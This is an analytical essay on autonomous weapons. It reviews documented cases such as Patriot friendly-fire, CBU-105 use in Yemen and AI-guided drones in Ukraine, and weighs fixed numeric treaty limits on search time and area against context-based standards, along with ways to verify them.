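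The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the Patriots' performance over the whole campaign. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas the Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. This is the nearest thing to a published combat success for a weapon of this kind. It shows that the software recognised real missiles, but not how well it rejected other objects, and the missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

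Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot units mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. Those two errors made up 18% of the 11 Patriot engagements because there were only nine real missiles to engage and more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The error rate per flight is only a rough measure, since some aircraft never flew near a Patriot and others passed several. The Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft by some 60 Patriot units in the millions.

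The Board judged that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It found that the encrypted identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war. The coalition had restricted what the Patriots should attack, but it had not adapted their target criteria and procedures to an airspace full of its own aircraft.

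### Forty submunitions and an eight-second search

The CBU-105, an American bomb also called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, has every kind of limit the ICRC recommends. The arms researcher Jenzen-Jones describes how it works. The bomb opens in the air and releases ten canisters on parachutes. Near the ground, each canister spins and throws out four submunitions, which search the area below with infrared and laser sensors. A submunition that detects a suitable vehicle fires a copper slug and a ring of smaller fragments at it. One that detects nothing should destroy itself after eight seconds, or at a height of about 15 metres. If that fails, its battery should go dead within minutes of landing.

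The bomb can therefore make at most 40 strikes, each after a search of a few seconds over a small area. Its manufacturer, Textron, said it was made to target armoured vehicles. Under American export rules, buyers had to agree to use it only against clearly defined military targets, away from places where civilians were known to be present or normally lived. The rules also required that no more than 1% of submunitions remain unexploded after arming.

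Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2016) counts at least six CBU-105 attacks by the Saudi-led coalition fighting Houthi forces. The table combines its findings from field visits, witnesses, photographs and video.

| Date and place | Military presence nearby | People hurt | Signs of malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2015, al-Shaaf | None described | None reported | None reported |
| 27 April 2015, al-Amar | Military complex 2–3 km away | Two or three, at least two of them probably civilians | Submunitions still attached to a canister; explosions reported into the next day |
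| 21 May 2015, Sanhan | Guards in the fort that was hit | Ten guards | At least 20 unexploded submunitions |
| 29 June 2015, Harf Sofian | None described | None reported | None reported; Amnesty International found an empty canister |
| 12 December 2015, al-Hayma | Military port 1.5 km from the village | A woman and two children, at home | Canisters drifted towards the village |
| 15 February 2016, Amran | Houthi fighters in huts by the quarry road; a base over 2 km away | None | Eight submunitions still attached to three canisters, and one lying loose |

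The buyer had promised to keep the weapon away from civilians, but this limit on setting failed. Nothing in the bomb could enforce it, so it depended entirely on the people who planned the attack and flew the aircraft. Al-Amar was holding its weekly market when the parachutes appeared, and a resident told Human Rights Watch that hundreds of people fled, leaving their goods, cars and animals behind. Researchers later saw where he had found two of the canisters, about 100 metres from the village.

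The area limit failed at al-Hayma. Witnesses told Human Rights Watch that the canisters were falling towards the port when the wind carried some of them towards the fishing village. Doctors had to amputate a woman's lower leg, and her four-year-old daughter was also wounded. The bomb has a guidance kit that corrects for wind, and Jenzen-Jones gives its typical error as 26 metres. But the kit steers the bomb only until it opens and releases the canisters, which then hang from parachutes and can drift. A danger area based on the 26-metre figure would not have included that drift. At Amran, a resident of a village less than a kilometre from the cement factory said that no submunitions landed in the village, which suggests that the wind was more favourable or the aim was better.

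Evidence that the time limit failed is mixed. The resident of al-Amar heard about 15 small explosions over two hours and about 20 more the next day. Submunitions with an eight-second timer and a battery that runs out within minutes should not explode that late. But he didn't see what exploded, and coalition aircraft made dozens of other attacks in the area on the first day. The photographs of submunitions still attached to their canisters are stronger evidence of a failure, though one that happened before the search began.

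According to Jenzen-Jones, a submunition cannot arm unless its canister completes the release sequence. Submunitions still attached to their canisters were therefore probably less dangerous than a failed mine, though a villager could not have known that. The American standard counts only submunitions that remain unexploded "after arming". On a literal reading, a bomb whose canisters all hit the ground without releasing anything would leave 40 explosive charges behind and still meet the standard. The rules for self-destructing mines have the same gap.

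The loose submunition at Amran is harder to explain this way, since it had apparently left its canister but neither found a target nor destroyed itself. The 20 unexploded submunitions at Sanhan also look bad for the manufacturer. If all of them had armed, a 1% failure rate would mean the coalition had dropped 50 bombs there, but the photographer who visited the site reported only 11 canisters.

Human Rights Watch found no armoured vehicles, damaged or intact, at any of the strike locations it documented. The sensors may not have mistaken houses for tanks, because a submunition that works correctly and finds no target still explodes in the air, and the fragments could hurt somebody below. The sensors' error rate in Yemen is unknown. But the coalition appears to have released anti-armour weapons over places with no armoured vehicles, so the attacks endangered villagers for little or no military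 gain. In another incident, residents said cluster munitions had hit a military truck with a family inside, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm this. If the weapon was a CBU-105, its sensors may have worked as intended and still led to a strike on civilians.

Human Rights Watch campaigns against cluster munitions, so its researchers looked for failures. But its photographs and the factory markings on the remains are good evidence of which weapon the coalition used and that parts of it malfunctioned. They don't establish an overall failure rate, because nobody outside the coalition knows how many bombs its aircraft dropped. Saudi Arabia has admitted using the CBU-105 only once.

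### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing two men and a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that software had guided the drone without a pilot. According to Ukrainian officers and drone experts, its operators had programmed it to fly to that particular petrol station and then choose a target there, most likely a propane tank.

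The drones that attacked the city carried cameras but no antennas, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that about six flew together without transmitting any radio signals. The onboard computer, a commercial Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars, was not encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that showed what it had been trained to attack. The code is the strongest evidence of autonomy, because a missing antenna rules out radio control but some piloted drones receive their commands through a fibre-optic cable.

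Investigators described narrow settings, under which the drone was to attack a certain kind of object at one chosen place and could strike only once. Nobody has published how long it could search, how far it could stray from the petrol station or what it would do if it found no tank. Neither these limits nor a target profile that matched propane tanks perfectly would have made the attack lawful if the petrol station was a civilian object, as petrol stations normally are. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed these drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres.

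The deaths are also weak evidence of how well the drone recognised targets. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded before reaching its intended target. A fault in navigation or steering seems more likely than a mistaken identification, and a piloted drone could have hit the same building. The drone might have recognised the tanks correctly, and might have dived at them even with people beside them.

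Ukrainian officials let reporters photograph the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. But the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the article, and the investigators are from one side in the war. Meduza and The Insider draw on the same New York Times report, so they don't confirm it independently. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the research institute CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The claim that the drone chose its final target by itself is plausible and well supported for a wartime incident, but the evidence is weaker than a published technical inquiry would provide.

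It is also unclear whether the strike would count as autonomous under the understanding the GGE's chair recorded in September. A person had chosen the petrol station, and the software chose only among the objects there. That is closer to attacking a specific group of objects than to searching the whole city for propane tanks.

### Ten drones in "Terminator mode"

A Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, reportedly in mid-2024, appears to have had no limit on target type. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist in 2026 that his company's drones flew to the front line without any video or radio link and attacked whatever they found in a particular area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that the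 test used ten drones, and that people who later flew piloted drones over the area concluded it had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck.

If this account is right, the only known limits on the attack were the area, the number of drones and their battery life. Civilians' safety then depended entirely on whether the area was empty of them, which nobody has documented. The reported result leaves most of the ten drones unaccounted for. Several may have hit the same truck, while others may have crashed or found nothing. Someone viewing bodies through a drone's camera afterwards can't always tell a soldier from a civilian, or someone who was fighting from someone who was trying to surrender.

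Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially fields no weapons that select and engage targets without people. The claim comes from a drone manufacturer speaking at a press event, and his company says it has not repeated the trial. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the armed forces were also testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza reported in August that those tests had caused no known deaths.

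Descriptions of other drones are even less detailed. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone, used near Sumy, identifies and selects targets by image recognition, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. An analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says that Ukraine's Hornet drone can select its own target once it has entered Russian territory. This would be a geographic limit on activation, but he doesn't describe which targets the Hornet can select or how it detects that it has entered Russian territory.

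UN experts reported in 2021 that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted retreating forces in Libya. They did not show that any Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself, or that one had killed anybody while doing so. They also did not publish the target profile, boundary or time limit that its users had set, so the case can't show whether any of those limits worked.

### Why the evidence is so thin

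Journalists have nothing to report when a weapon searches for 20 minutes, rejects every bus it sees and then becomes inert, so news coverage can't show whether one flight in 20 or one in 2,000 ends in a fatal crash. The Patriot shootdowns are unusual because the Defense Science Board published the number of friendly flights as well as the number of errors, so outsiders can at least estimate a rate. A similar estimate for drones would need records of every search, including those that ended without a strike.

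Failures can also be easier to study than successes. Outsiders could photograph the Nvidia computers in Zaporizhzhia because two of the drones had not exploded, and investigators could read the target list because nobody had encrypted it. Russia could encrypt future lists with ordinary software. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so even a willing owner might be unable to establish what went wrong.

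Armed forces keep the settings of autonomous weapons secret because an enemy who knew the target profile could build better decoys. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the Saudi-led coalition never published what it was aiming at in al-Amar. This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a limit failed or was never set. Investigators who find a wrecked drone outside a military area, for example, may not know whether it crossed its boundary or had none.

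The word "autonomous" causes further confusion. The British inquiry listed "autonomous" operation among the causes of the Tornado's loss, by which it meant that the battery was working without a proper link to headquarters. Fedorov announced that Ukrainian interceptors were autonomously shooting down Russian attack drones, but *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* reports him as saying that an operator still selects the target and gives the command. Similarly, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that people had controlled the robots remotely in a comparable earlier operation.

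Research from before the Zaporizhzhia strike suggests that such exaggeration was common. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI systems in Ukraine typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. Developers said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides had the capability but did not use it widely. These findings may now be out of date, because armies can change drone software much faster than researchers can visit the front.

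A Ukrainian officer described Russia's MS001 drone as a "digital predator" that could choose its own targets, according to TechSpot. The captured wreck contained the same kind of Nvidia computer as the drones in Zaporizhzhia, but also a radio modem for sending data and communicating with other drones. An investigator could not tell from the hardware alone whether a person had approved the drone's last target.

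## Should a treaty fix numbers or leave the limits to context?

No treaty specifies how many minutes an autonomous weapon may search or how much ground it may cover, so an investigator with a drone's complete settings could not tell whether its search had been too long. A treaty could set a figure, such as 30 minutes, which lawyers call a rule, or a test that depends on the circumstances, which they call a standard. Road law uses both. A speed limit of 80 kilometres per hour is easy to enforce, but it lets people drive at 80 in fog and stops them from driving at 100 on an empty road. A duty to drive safely requires drivers to slow down in fog, but the driver and the police may disagree about what speed was safe.

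IHL mostly uses standards. "Excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions have no figures attached, whereas the 30-day limit for scattered mines is a rule. Two invented clauses show how a treaty might limit search time and area each way:

- **Fixed rule:** "After activation, an autonomous weapon must not search for more than 30 minutes, or over more than 20 square kilometres, without a new human decision."
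- **Standard:** "An autonomous weapon must not search for longer, or over a larger area, than allows its user to anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law requires."

The standard resembles the GGE's text, which contains no figures. The figures in the fixed rule are only examples, and a negotiator who proposed them would have to explain why the limit should not be 20 or 50 minutes.

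### How negotiators drew a line around cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosive submunitions. In May 2008, 107 governments met in Dublin to negotiate a ban, in a process that Norway had started outside the CCW. The resulting Convention on Cluster Munitions, in the text that the United Nations publishes, covers munitions whose submunitions each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition only if it meets all of these conditions:

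- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

States that wanted to keep cluster munitions had proposed a different kind of number. They would have allowed weapons with a failure rate below, for example, 1%, as the New Zealand military judge Riordan explains in an introductory note, *Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Their opponents answered that such rates come from tests in perfect conditions, whereas in combat submunitions get caught in foliage or land on soft soil and roofs. Norwegian People's Aid, Norway's defence research institute and the explosives expert Colin King studied how the M85, a submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, performed in Lebanon. Their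 report informed the negotiations, and states decided that a self-destruct mechanism was not enough to exempt a weapon. Most of the conditions they chose instead describe things that someone with a sample munition can count, weigh or find by taking it apart.

*Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the negotiations, traces the weight limits to Ove Dullum, a Norwegian defence scientist who wanted a simple definition without loopholes. French officials saw that an upper weight limit would also let them keep APACHE, a weapon for attacking runways. France and Norway both wanted to avoid banning sensor-guided artillery munitions such as BONUS. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who led the talks on the definition, made states defend their proposed exemptions in open meetings, often with King there to assess their technical claims. Many delegates saw that most of the proposals were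 attempts to protect weapons their sponsors already owned. MacKay's own draft included the limit of fewer than ten submunitions but no weight limit, because he thought nobody had yet made a convincing case for one. The weight limits were added after Norway circulated an explanation.

The line they drew separates weapons that work in similar ways. BONUS and SMArt 155 shells each release two heavy submunitions and are exempt. The CBU-105 bomb, which the Saudi-led coalition dropped in Yemen, is banned because it releases 40 submunitions that each weigh less than 4 kilograms. Its manufacturer, Textron, had argued that the bomb avoided the humanitarian problems of cluster munitions because its submunitions attack individual targets and have several backup mechanisms.

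Delegates were still arguing about the figures four days before they adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to the Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008). Spain called the limit on the number of submunitions arbitrary. Venezuela said there was no evidence to rule out that a munition meeting every condition could still be indiscriminate. Finland and Benin warned that technology would overtake the criteria. Austria wanted to define the exempt weapons by their effects and to require states to report on new ones. Britain wanted precise criteria, because otherwise each government would decide whether its own weapons were legal.

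The ICRC supported the weight limit because it would prevent states from compensating for a limit on numbers by other means. Borrie describes a French artillery shell, the Ogre, that contained 63 submunitions of 244 grams each, about 15 kilograms in all. Under the weight limit, a shell with the same load could hold no more than three submunitions, because each would have to weigh over 4 kilograms.

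But the convention limits the number of submunitions in each munition, not in an attack. Gunners can fire 20 BONUS shells and release 40 submunitions, as many as a CBU-105 does, without using a prohibited weapon. The convention also doesn't limit the error rate of target recognition. BONUS is exempt even though 3 of the 25 munitions in its developers' published test firings attacked something that was not a target. Negotiators had good reason to distrust test results, but by not relying on them, they left recognition errors to the general rules of IHL.

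The convention's figures have been harder to reinterpret than a general phrase would have been. In 2012, arms industry representatives appeared to argue that one munition left so few duds that it shouldn't count as a cluster munition. Norway (2012) replied in its *Norwegian statement on compliance* that negotiators had rejected failure rates as a criterion and that the explicit, cumulative conditions left "no ambiguity". The industry would have had a better argument if the convention had banned only munitions that cause "unacceptable harm", the phrase in the declaration that launched the negotiations. Norway's statement doesn't show how every government reads the text, and the convention doesn't bind the United States, which made the CBU-105, or Saudi Arabia, which used it.

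### What a figure can do that a standard cannot

Engineers can build and repeatedly test a timer that locks the attack function after 30 minutes, but they cannot build one that locks it when the user can no longer anticipate the effects, because that depends on the age of the user's photographs of the area, any curfew and the traffic. An army can also write a numerical limit into a purchase contract and teach it to new officers quickly, and allies who fight together can check that they are applying the same one.

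If a treaty sets a general standard rather than numbers, the argument shifts to its wording. In a United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair explains that he replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" because the old terms were ambiguous, but it isn't obvious that "material" is much clearer. The wording can also change who judges the attack. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the United States proposed in March to replace "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care", and that many delegations objected that this was too weak. An officer can act in good faith and still approve a search that is far too large, and an investigator would have to establish what she honestly believed at the time.

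Finland's objection that figures become outdated is serious for autonomous weapons, but it doesn't always count against a fixed limit. Under a standard that depends on context, a commander can use better target recognition to search more ground at the same risk to civilians. A fixed maximum area prevents this, so the improvement makes civilians safer. The objection is stronger where better recognition would let an army replace artillery with safer autonomous weapons, because an old limit could prevent the change.

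A time limit, by contrast, becomes weaker as munitions get faster, which is why the sample rule also limits the area.

### A torpedo and a loitering munition

Suppose a warship in mid-ocean has detected an enemy submarine about 12 kilometres away but knows its position only roughly. The crew can fire a torpedo that searches for the sound of that class of submarine. The torpedo starts searching as soon as it enters the water, travels at 74 kilometres per hour and has sonar that covers a strip 2 kilometres wide. There are no civilian ships within 50 kilometres.

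Under the fixed rule, the torpedo has to stop once it has searched 20 square kilometres, which happens after 10 kilometres, or about eight minutes. It never reaches the submarine, so the rule has prevented an attack that endangered almost no civilians. Under the standard, the commander could allow the full 30 minutes, in which the torpedo would travel 37 kilometres and search 74 square kilometres, still well away from other ships.

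Now suppose the same warship is in a busy strait, with a ferry 3 kilometres away. The torpedo could reach the ferry in less than two and a half minutes, but the fixed rule allows the search. IHL might still forbid it, but the fixed rule adds no further protection. The standard does, because it requires the commander to consider whether she knows what the torpedo will do when it detects the sound of a ferry.

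For the loitering munition in the air-defence radar example, the fixed rule gives more sensible results. The 90-minute search of the whole 300-square-kilometre district breaks both limits, while a 30-minute search of the ridge is within them. But the rule would also allow a 30-minute search of 20 square kilometres of a city. It also doesn't account for how old the commander's information is, so a better rule would count the minutes from the last reliable look at the area.

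The standard has a different problem on the ridge, where two officers could honestly say that they anticipated the effects and still set very different time limits. If one civilian enters every two hours on average, an officer who accepts a 5% chance that somebody has entered must end the search about 6 minutes after the last look, while one who accepts a 50% chance can continue for 83 minutes. To make them agree, states would have to say how much risk is acceptable, which would bring a number back into the standard.

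An army could also satisfy the fixed rule without reducing the danger. It could divide the district into 15 boxes of 20 square kilometres and send a munition to each. Or it could program an alert every 29 minutes, so that an officer could restart the half-hour limit by pressing a button, without learning anything new. BONUS shells raise the same difficulty for the cluster munition limit. To prevent such workarounds, a treaty would have to count the total area covered by all the munitions sent on one decision, and require new information before the next decision.

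Designers may build up to whatever limit a treaty sets. A manufacturer whose customers need only a 10-minute search might still offer 30 minutes because the law allows it, and buyers might come to treat 30 minutes as safe. This has happened often enough with other legal limits to be a reasonable worry, though negotiators can reduce the risk by stating that a search within the limit may still be unlawful. Borrie mentions that campaigners made a similar argument about the draft of Article 2(2)(c). Its opening words referred to the weapon's effects, so they argued that a munition that met every technical condition might still be illegal if it caused those effects. The final wording, "in order to avoid" such effects, reads more like a statement of purpose, which weakens the argument. A treaty on autonomous weapons should state explicitly that both tests apply.

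### Who wants figures?

The governments most opposed to new binding rules prefer standards. The *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) from Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom, and the United States would allow states to develop only weapons whose effects users can anticipate and control as distinction and proportionality require. To this end, developers should consider measures, such as self-destruct mechanisms, to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" the types of targets and the duration, geographical scope and scale of operation.

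The draft articles contain no figures, and the duty is only to consider the measures, so a developer could consider a time limit and reject it. On a literal reading, a feature that makes the search longer also "affects" its duration. The articles are more specific for commanders. When assessing proportionality, they should consider which civilians and military targets may be in the area while the weapon is operating. Feasible precautions may include changing the place or time of the operation, giving warnings and monitoring the weapon. These instructions are sensible, but under Article 7 the draft articles create no legal obligation.

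The United States defended this approach in 2024 by saying that IHL already supplies the framework and that states should spell out how it applies to these weapons. Australia didn't support negotiating a binding instrument at that time, according to a summary of governments' views by Stop Killer Robots (2024).

Treaty supporters have mostly argued for binding duties rather than numerical limits. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) lists a draft Protocol VI to the CCW and a separate proposal on elements for a legally binding instrument. The ICRC's recommended limits on duration and area contain no numbers either, and neither does the criterion Argentina suggested in 2024, "significant human control" over a weapon's critical functions.

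A binding treaty could therefore set standards without any figures, and a voluntary code could set exact figures. For *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed officials from every UN regional group and found that the public debate can misleadingly appear to be a simple choice for or against a treaty. They advise any state that wants an instrument, binding or not, to build on the GGE's rolling text. That would mean starting from a standard and adding figures later, if at all.

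Whether a government favors numerical limits also doesn't depend on how strict it wants the law to be. At the Diplomatic Conference in Dublin, Austria was prepared to delete the exemption for advanced munitions, but it distrusted the technical criteria. Britain, which wanted to keep weapons it owned, argued for precise criteria. It warned the conference that governments would each assess their own systems, yet in 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles that leave this assessment to each government. The change may be reasonable, because a submunition's weight is the same everywhere, while how long a weapon can safely search for targets depends on where it is used.

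Singapore's delegate said in the GGE's final session, according to a United Nations transcript, that a user can set mission parameters but can never determine the exact circumstances of an engagement, such as a sudden change in the weather or what the enemy does. He was discussing the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the distinction also applies to treaty limits. A numerical limit restricts the parameters, which the user controls. A context-based standard also requires the user to think about the circumstances she expects, though she may misjudge them.

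### Between a figure and a judgement

Negotiators could set different figures for different classes of weapon. The mine rules already set separate limits for drifting sea mines and mines scattered from aircraft. A treaty could allow a torpedo a large search area in the open ocean but a drone only a small one near a town. Deciding which class a weapon belongs to would be difficult. The cluster munition negotiators worried that a ban on munitions might miss containers fixed to aircraft, such as the Hayes dispenser of the Vietnam War era. According to Borrie, one B-52 bomber with two of these dispensers could drop up to 77,040 small grenades in a single run. The negotiators added a clause to cover such containers, then changed the definition again because Britain feared that the clause would cover its helicopter rockets.

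They also excluded munitions "designed exclusively for an air defence role", at Britain's insistence. If a treaty on autonomous weapons had a similar exclusion, an owner might call any armed drone an interceptor. Classes based on how a weapon is used would be harder to abuse than classes based on its name. A treaty could set one limit for weapons that a person is watching and can stop, and a lower limit for weapons that nobody can. A Harpy without a data link would then have a stricter limit than a Harop with an operator, although the airframes are related.

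Another option is a default limit that commanders may exceed if the reasons are recorded. The sample rule could end with "unless a senior officer records why civilians are absent, how recent the information is and why a smaller search would not suffice". The torpedo in mid-ocean would easily pass this test. The search of the whole radar district would probably fail, because the officer would have to explain why civilians were absent from an area with two villages and a main road. Exceptions could become routine, and if an army exceeded the default in 90 of 100 searches, the limit would hardly restrict it. States should therefore at least have to report how often they use the exception.

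Governments might find it easier to accept limits that they set themselves. Each would fix and record a maximum search time and area for every autonomous weapon before fielding it. The American directive comes fairly close to this, since it requires a weapon to stop at the limits its commander intended, but it sets no maximum for the weapon. A government could choose nine hours and 1,000 square kilometres, but it would have to defend that choice to its own lawyers, and an officer who exceeded those limits would clearly have broken a rule. Britain's warning in Dublin applies here too, because two armies could call very different searches legal.

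Figures in an annex would be easier to change than those in the body of a treaty. Canada pointed out in Dublin that parties could amend the cluster munition convention by a two-thirds majority and could respond to new weapons at their regular meetings. Within the CCW, where decisions require consensus, one government could block any revision, and Løvold's account of Russia's objections in November suggests that one would. A treaty outside the CCW could let a majority tighten the figures and require a larger majority to loosen them. Some states would then refuse to join, because the other parties could outlaw a weapon that those states had just bought. Letting each state opt out of a change would reassure them, but different limits would soon apply to different parties.

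A treaty would probably be most useful if it combined a standard for every search with a maximum area for weapons that search over land and that nobody can stop. An area limit is better than a time limit alone because faster munitions can search more area in the same time. Defensive guns and weapons at sea need separate treatment. The maximum would still allow some bad searches, but it would rule out the largest ones without anyone having to prove what a commander could anticipate.

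### Could anyone check the settings?

An inspector can open a cluster munition, count the submunitions and weigh one. A time limit on a loitering munition is harder to verify, because the owner can change a timer from 30 minutes to 90 as soon as the inspector leaves. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, notes more generally that efforts to detect misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring.

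Monitoring large data centres wouldn't help much either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which examines how to check rules on large-scale AI, warns that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia used a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

Functional tests are the easiest check. Inspectors could start a munition's timer on the ground and see whether the attack function locks after 30 minutes, but they would not learn whether a hidden command disables the timer. Nuclear inspectors accepted a similar gap when checking their own instruments. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that inspectors under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia mainly checked that neutron detectors responded to a test source, and did little to test the controlling software for tampering.

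A stronger method is attestation, in which a chip uses cryptography to prove which software it is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes it for AI chips, together with rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older version. In a munition, the approved software could reject any search time above 30 minutes that the crew entered. This works only for a numerical limit, because software can't prove that a commander was able to anticipate an attack's effects. It also assumes that the owner hasn't replaced the chip, and few armies would let a rival's inspectors examine their targeting code.

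Logs could help with both kinds of clause. The launcher, which survives the attack, would record the target profile, boundary and time limit when the crew loaded them, the time of the last surveillance images, and the name of the officer who approved the search. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests tamper-evident logs for chips used in AI development, and the same technique would work for a launcher. Each entry *eₙ* gets a code *hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*), where *H* is a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. If someone later changes an entry, its code and every later code no longer match.

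The army could deposit the latest code with a neutral organisation every day. The code would reveal nothing about the settings, so the enemy could not use it to build decoys. After a disputed strike, investigators could ask for the log and check it against the deposited code. They would see whether the search area exceeded 20 square kilometres, and they would have some of the evidence needed to apply the standard, such as whether the photographs were 20 minutes or 20 hours old. But the log can't prove that the crew entered everything, or that the munition stayed within its settings. An army could also launch from equipment that keeps no log. People inside the army may be the only ones who know, so whistleblower programmes matter here, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that they are widely applicable.

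Before an army fields a weapon, its lawyers conduct a legal review to determine whether it could be used lawfully. The United States and its partners include such reviews in their draft articles, along with rigorous testing. A review could state the largest area, longest search and types of surroundings that the tests covered. Any software update that went beyond these limits would need a new review. Governments rarely publish these documents, so a review mainly restrains an army that wants to obey the law. The GGE's final report also dropped a provision on reviewing later changes to targeting functions, the updates that matter most.

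Hardware limits are easier for outsiders to check. Inspectors can measure a fuel tank or battery and count the missiles on a drone. But fuel limits the whole flight, not just the search. Suppose a munition flies at 200 kilometres per hour and carries fuel for an hour. It has 30 minutes left to search if its users launch it 100 kilometres from the target area, and 57 minutes if they launch it from 10 kilometres away. A tank small enough to limit the search to 30 minutes from 10 kilometres would leave only 3 minutes to search from 100 kilometres.

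The cluster munition convention has no inspectors. As Riordan explains, members report each year on the types, numbers and technical characteristics of their stockpiles, and they can ask the UN Secretary-General to seek clarification from another member. A treaty on autonomous weapons could begin in the same way, with reports on the maximum search time and area of each type of weapon. Some reports might be false, but if a munition declared to search for 30 minutes struck a village two hours after activation, its owner would have to explain the discrepancy.
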